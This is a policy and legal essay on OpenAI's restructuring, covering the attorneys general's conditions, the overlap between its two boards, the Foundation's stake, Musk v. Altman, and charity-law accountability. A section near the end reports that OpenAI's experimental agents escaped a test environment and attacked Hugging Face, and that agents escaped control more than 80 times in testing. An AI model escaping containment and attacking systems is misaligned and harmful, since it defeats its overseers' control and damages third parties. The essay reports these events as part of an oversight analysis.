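Suppose the company wants to lobby against a bill that would delay the same release. In 2019 the mission would have come first. Under the 2025 terms the directors probably go back to balancing it against profit, because the mission-only rule doesn't expressly cover lobbying. The oversight role quoted in paragraph 9 concerns "model development and deployment", which fits lobbying poorly, though someone could argue that opposing a safety law is itself a safety issue. The Foundation could still replace directors whose lobbying harmed the mission, but that is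 a slow and drastic response to a single campaign. The coalition regretted this gap in November 2025. The gap matters because laws could constrain every AI company, including those that no charity controls.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's powers over the company matter only if its directors are willing to use them, and after the restructuring every director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. LAist quoted Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The coalition doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart.

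Paragraph 14 addressed this by requiring that, within a year, "at least one current [Foundation] director" besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone.

Whether this met the condition depends on the word "current". If it means a director at the time OpenAI signed the memorandum, then appointing a newcomer was not enough, and one of the existing members had to leave the company's board. If it means a director at the deadline, Christiano counts. The Delaware Department of Justice had described the condition more simply, as at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, and OpenAI has clearly met that version.

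The distinction makes little difference to the overlap between the boards. With Christiano, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both; moving an existing director would have left eight of ten. Christiano's appointment also fits the coalition's November 2025 request for a new, independent director with relevant expertise. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls it a last-minute step that did the bare minimum. "Last-minute" is a little unfair, since the appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline, but the report is right that directors with duties to both organisations still make up most of the board.

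Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, which excludes employees, managers and anyone whose relationships could compromise their judgment. But the company's own board decides whether a relationship is compromising. In September 2026 the coalition said that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, and both financial companies are OpenAI customers. The coalition rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant but accepted that it met a narrow definition of independence because Altman was the only director who worked there. Because OpenAI's directors judge their own independence, an attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach.

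The company must also have audit, compensation and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors (paragraph 16), but as of September OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that they existed. Under paragraph 21, directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so directors are taught about loyalty to the charity partly by an officer of the business.

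### The Foundation's stake and what it does with the money

The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, in the recapitalization. It also received a warrant entitling it to an undisclosed number of further shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition couldn't judge whether the stake and warrant were fair compensation for the Foundation's old rights to profits above the investors' caps, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of the caps or the warrant.

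The stake made the Foundation the largest nonprofit organisation in the United States, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026). Despite its name, it is not legally a private foundation, so the law does not require it to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, and neither does the memorandum. Shortly before the restructuring, OpenAI had promised $50 million to support nonprofits, about 0.04% of the stake's value. In March 2026 the Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, a large increase. The coalition pointed out that this is still less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, and that a private foundation would have to distribute 5%. OpenAI has also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but did not give a schedule for the Foundation's spending at the time.

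The warrant could also affect safety decisions. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise implies a company worth at least $5 trillion, and more if it issues new shares. The coalition worried that this target and its deadline give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needs caution, which might bias the committee's decisions about releases. The mission-only rule forbids the committee from considering any shareholder's financial interest, which should include the Foundation's own. But directors who expect the money to do a lot of good may find it easier to believe that a model is safe.

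One objection to this worry is that the Foundation doesn't need its equity to keep control. Under paragraphs 2 and 7, control depends on Class N stock, whatever share of the company the Foundation owns. The coalition calculated that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% if the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 all went into new shares, but its right to appoint directors stayed the same. The Foundation could in principle sell its ordinary shares and the warrant, give away the proceeds, and keep appointing the company's directors with no financial reason to hurry.

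The objection is right about the legal text, under which control does not require a large stake, but it is less convincing as a practical solution. A sale on that scale would be slow, might lower the share price, and would remove the block of votes that makes it hard for investors to dismiss directors. It would also leave the overlap between the boards unchanged. The coalition observed that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments chiefly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

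### Reports, notice and enforcement in court

The remaining conditions are meant to let the attorneys general see what OpenAI is doing and respond in time. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). Paragraph 18 requires members of the Foundation's board to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior staff of the company to be available to meet it every quarter. It also requires OpenAI to provide timely information for those meetings.

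Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't begin until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and it pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review such a step (paragraph 20). The attorney general has no veto, so one who objects still has to persuade OpenAI or a court. Paragraph 19 doesn't expressly cover a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of changes to the committee's authority but sets no minimum period.

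The coalition thought in November 2025 that these terms might produce more oversight in practice than the old structure had, even though the Foundation controlled less. The attorneys general had always been able to investigate, but now they had scheduled meetings and specific promises to check. Nothing about the meetings is public, so it is hard to know whether oversight has increased. The annual report should have been the easiest condition for outsiders to verify, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one, though the restructuring's first anniversary passed on 28 October 2026.

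If OpenAI breaks its promises, the dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco under paragraph 24. In May 2025 OpenAI had left open how much authority California had, so its consent to that court's jurisdiction is a gain for Bonta's office. But the memorandum sets no penalties, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. Under paragraph 27, the agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, which means a later attorney general could release OpenAI from it.

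Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses that no charity controls. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the regular meetings and "timely information" in paragraph 18 had not given his office what it needed when a serious incident occurred.

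## Whether charity law can hold AI executives to account

The caption of Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit cites no charity statute, although his office supervises the Foundation and could have used its charity-law powers. If charity law is a good way to hold an AI company's leaders to account, an incident in which OpenAI lost control of its own agents seems like an obvious time to use it.

### Lessons from other charities

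The main attraction of charity law is that it is already in force. OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary AI company, owe a legal duty to a public purpose. An attorney general can enforce that duty before anyone is harmed, and a court can remove a director who breaches it.

New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, is probably the best evidence that these remedies can work against a powerful leader. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in 2020. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had run the NRA for three decades, had breached his duties and should repay more than $4.3 million. A judge then barred him from paid office at the NRA for ten years.

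But much of the case against LaPierre concerned spending on things like private flights, and the jury didn't have to decide whether he had served the NRA's mission well. An executive who releases a dangerous model too early may not have taken any money. LaPierre also worked for the charity itself, whereas OpenAI's executives run a business that a charity controls.

Legal scholars have criticised how attorneys general use these powers. State charity offices are thinly staffed. Lott, Boris, Goldman and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted fewer than 400 full-time-equivalent staff across the country. Evelyn Brody, in *Whose Public?* (2004), warned that attorneys general may favour local interests or substitute their own judgment for a board's.

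The standard example is from 2002, when the trustees of a school for needy children planned to sell their controlling stake in Hershey, the chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would harm the local community and won an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the plan. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated from share prices that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's.

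Share prices are a poor measure of a charity's success, so the estimate is of little use in judging OpenAI. The attorney general's incentives are more relevant. The attorney general in the trust case was protecting local jobs rather than the children the trust existed to serve, and Bonta's first condition for OpenAI was that it stay in California.

### Musk v. Altman

Because so few people can sue over a charity's conduct, the public depends heavily on the attorneys general. Musk brought his own suit, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court in August 2024. He argued that the $38 million he gave OpenAI had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it. California's attorney general declined to join. *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Mathew, 2025) reports that the office did not see how the suit served the state's public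 interest.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. She called Musk's claim that a trust existed a toss-up, but said that if a trust did exist, the balance of fairness would favour him.

OpenAI then argued that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the judge twice declined to end the case on that ground, because the two sides disagreed about when the alleged breach took place. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit business dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

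After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors decided only the question of timing, so OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the verdict when he said they had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would appeal. Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court considered whether Altman and Brockman had breached a trust, and appeal courts usually defer to findings of fact.

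The time limit is less of a problem for an attorney general. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so a claim that arose in 2019 would stay open until 2029. The verdict against Musk doesn't bind Bonta, though his promise not to oppose the recapitalization would complicate a challenge to the restructuring itself.

The case also produced a lot of evidence. Altman and Brockman testified under oath, as did two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The attorneys general meet with OpenAI in private, so the public has learned more about OpenAI's leaders from a failed private lawsuit than from a year of official supervision.

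### Altman as director and as chief executive

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board. Even if an attorney general won such an order under charity law, Altman could remain chief executive. He owes the charity a director's duty because he sits on the Foundation's board. As chief executive, he answers to the company's board, and only that board could dismiss him. The Foundation could replace the company's board if it refused to do so, but nearly the same people sit on both boards.

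The gap in accountability is wider for other executives. Brockman, the company's president, was not a director of the charity as of September 2026, though his stake gives him a very large interest in the company's decisions.

Altman reportedly holds more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI overpays one of them by $100 million, and Altman owns a tenth of it. His stake might gain $10 million, while the Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, would bear about $25 million of the loss. Because the contract would be with the company and not the Foundation, an attorney general would have to show that Altman or his colleagues had failed in their separate duties to the Foundation.

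OpenAI has answered such concerns by saying that Altman discloses his interests and independent directors approve the deals. When it announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. This is roughly the procedure favored under *Oberly*. If Altman follows it each time, a charity-law case over his investments would be hard to win unless the approving directors were not really independent or he had hidden something from them.

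Federal officials face stricter rules. Under section 208 of the federal criminal code, most executive-branch employees commit a crime if they take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances, even if the decision was fair, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Senior officials must also file public reports of their holdings, whereas charity law doesn't require Altman to publish a full list of his. The largest gap in the federal rules is that section 208 doesn't cover the president. But a prosecutor mainly has to prove that an official took part in the decision, which is much easier than proving disloyalty. A stock market listing would narrow the difference somewhat, because securities rules require listed companies to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest.

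### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that by then Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

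This shows a limit of the 2025 terms that better compliance wouldn't remove. The attorneys general rely on OpenAI to tell them what is happening inside the company, and OpenAI didn't know. To find out sooner, the attorneys general would need their own technical staff or independent monitors inside the company.

Their formal inquiries came later. California served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware's became public on 2 November, when Baker reported it in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

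The complaint shows both the value and the limits of a subpoena. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The department also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. If the figure is right, Bonta's office learned of a pattern it could not have seen from the few publicised incidents. It still couldn't judge how serious most of the cases were, since a loss of control could mean anything from a brief error to a break-in.

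OpenAI's main public response to the attack was to say in August, before the lawsuit, that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. That addresses some of the safety concerns, but not the later allegation that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry.

Bonta's choice of unfair-competition and nuisance law suggests that he is treating OpenAI as an ordinary business. In the complaint's introduction, he calls it "a leading artificial intelligence business" and holds it to the responsibilities of "any business", without mentioning its mission.

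This approach has good practical advantages. In a nuisance case, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public, and the court can order OpenAI to fix the problem. To prove a breach of charitable duty, Bonta would need to show what the directors knew and why they acted as they did, using evidence that he says OpenAI is withholding. The unfair-competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counts many violations.

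Any penalties the Foundation had to pay, though, would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office is supposed to protect. Bonta could still bring a charity-law claim against individual directors, which could avoid this problem. Charity rules could in principle also enter the present case, because unfair-competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

States with no special role in supervising the Foundation have been at least as active. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman and OpenAI put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. The suit concerns Altman's conduct as chief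 executive, so Florida does not have to argue about which board he was serving.

Other states have so far mostly demanded information. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states that month. After the attack, 15 states wrote to Altman, and Alabama followed with its own subpoena. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, Alabama asked for the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern, although it had just joined the other states in asking OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. Such a list could help investigators find witnesses but could also discourage employees from putting their concerns in writing.

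### Elections and industry money

Voters elect the attorneys general of both Delaware and California. Jennings faced two challengers in Delaware's Democratic primary in September 2026, and her record on OpenAI became an issue. Dwayne Bensing, a civil rights lawyer, argued that the restructuring had left the public less safe. Jennings's campaign manager said that OpenAI's duty to guarantee safety and the nonprofit's continuing oversight wouldn't exist without her.

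Money linked to the AI industry also went into the race. In *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG*, Baker (2026) traced a $500,000 campaign for Jennings to a group called the Statehouse Fund. The fund had received $525,000 from Public First Action, a national political organisation that had received $40 million from Anthropic since February. Anthropic said its donations could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The Statehouse Fund says its purpose is to promote AI regulation, but its advertisements were about Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration and apparently didn't mention AI. Jennings's own campaign had spent or still held about $475,000, and Bensing's about $125,000.

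Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main rivals, so the risk with this money is that OpenAI could portray a tough decision by Jennings as a favour to a competitor, much as its lawyers did when they answered the petitioners in 2025. A separate committee was spending about $150,000 to support Jennings. Mike Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer who had once done limited legal work for OpenAI, gave that committee $246,000. He said that he had taken no part in the restructuring talks, that OpenAI had given the committee nothing, and that he and Jennings were old friends.

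None of this shows that money changed a decision. Jennings set her conditions for OpenAI about ten months before the Statehouse Fund's campaign began. News of her subpoena came out the day before the general election, but California had served its own a month earlier, so her subpoena can be explained without politics.

Jennings won the Democratic primary comfortably in September (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). She won a third term in November, when Democrats took every statewide office (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*). These results are weak evidence that voters approve of how she has handled OpenAI, because her office also prosecutes crimes and much of the campaign was about other matters. AI companies and their investors, however, have a strong reason to care about how she oversees OpenAI. Axios (2026),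 in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, counted nearly 30 races nationwide in which Leading the Future, a group that favours lighter regulation, had spent money by June.

### Companies that no charity controls

OpenAI appears to be the only leading AI company controlled by a charity. Google, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary listed companies. xAI has given up even its status as a public benefit corporation.

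Among other AI companies, Anthropic comes closest to OpenAI's model of control by a charity. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect most of its directors. But the trust exists to pursue Anthropic's own stated purpose and is not a charity, and attorneys general have no role in it comparable to their oversight of charities. By Anthropic's account, the company and certain long-standing stockholders could enforce the arrangement, and a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

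Charity law therefore can't set a standard for AI executives in general. If it made OpenAI more cautious, rivals that owe no such duty could still release similar models. This is the strongest version of the competitive argument OpenAI made in 2025, though it supports extending the duty to other companies at least as well as it supports relaxing OpenAI's. Strict enforcement might also discourage founders from choosing the charitable form, since OpenAI's leaders had to negotiate for a year with two attorneys general to change a structure their competitors never had.

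New legislation, which charity law had seemed to make unnecessary, could apply parts of the OpenAI settlement to every large developer. For example, it could require directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, or require a committee with the power to halt a release. Legislators would have to define a public purpose for companies that never adopted one, and choose an enforcer with the staff to check compliance.
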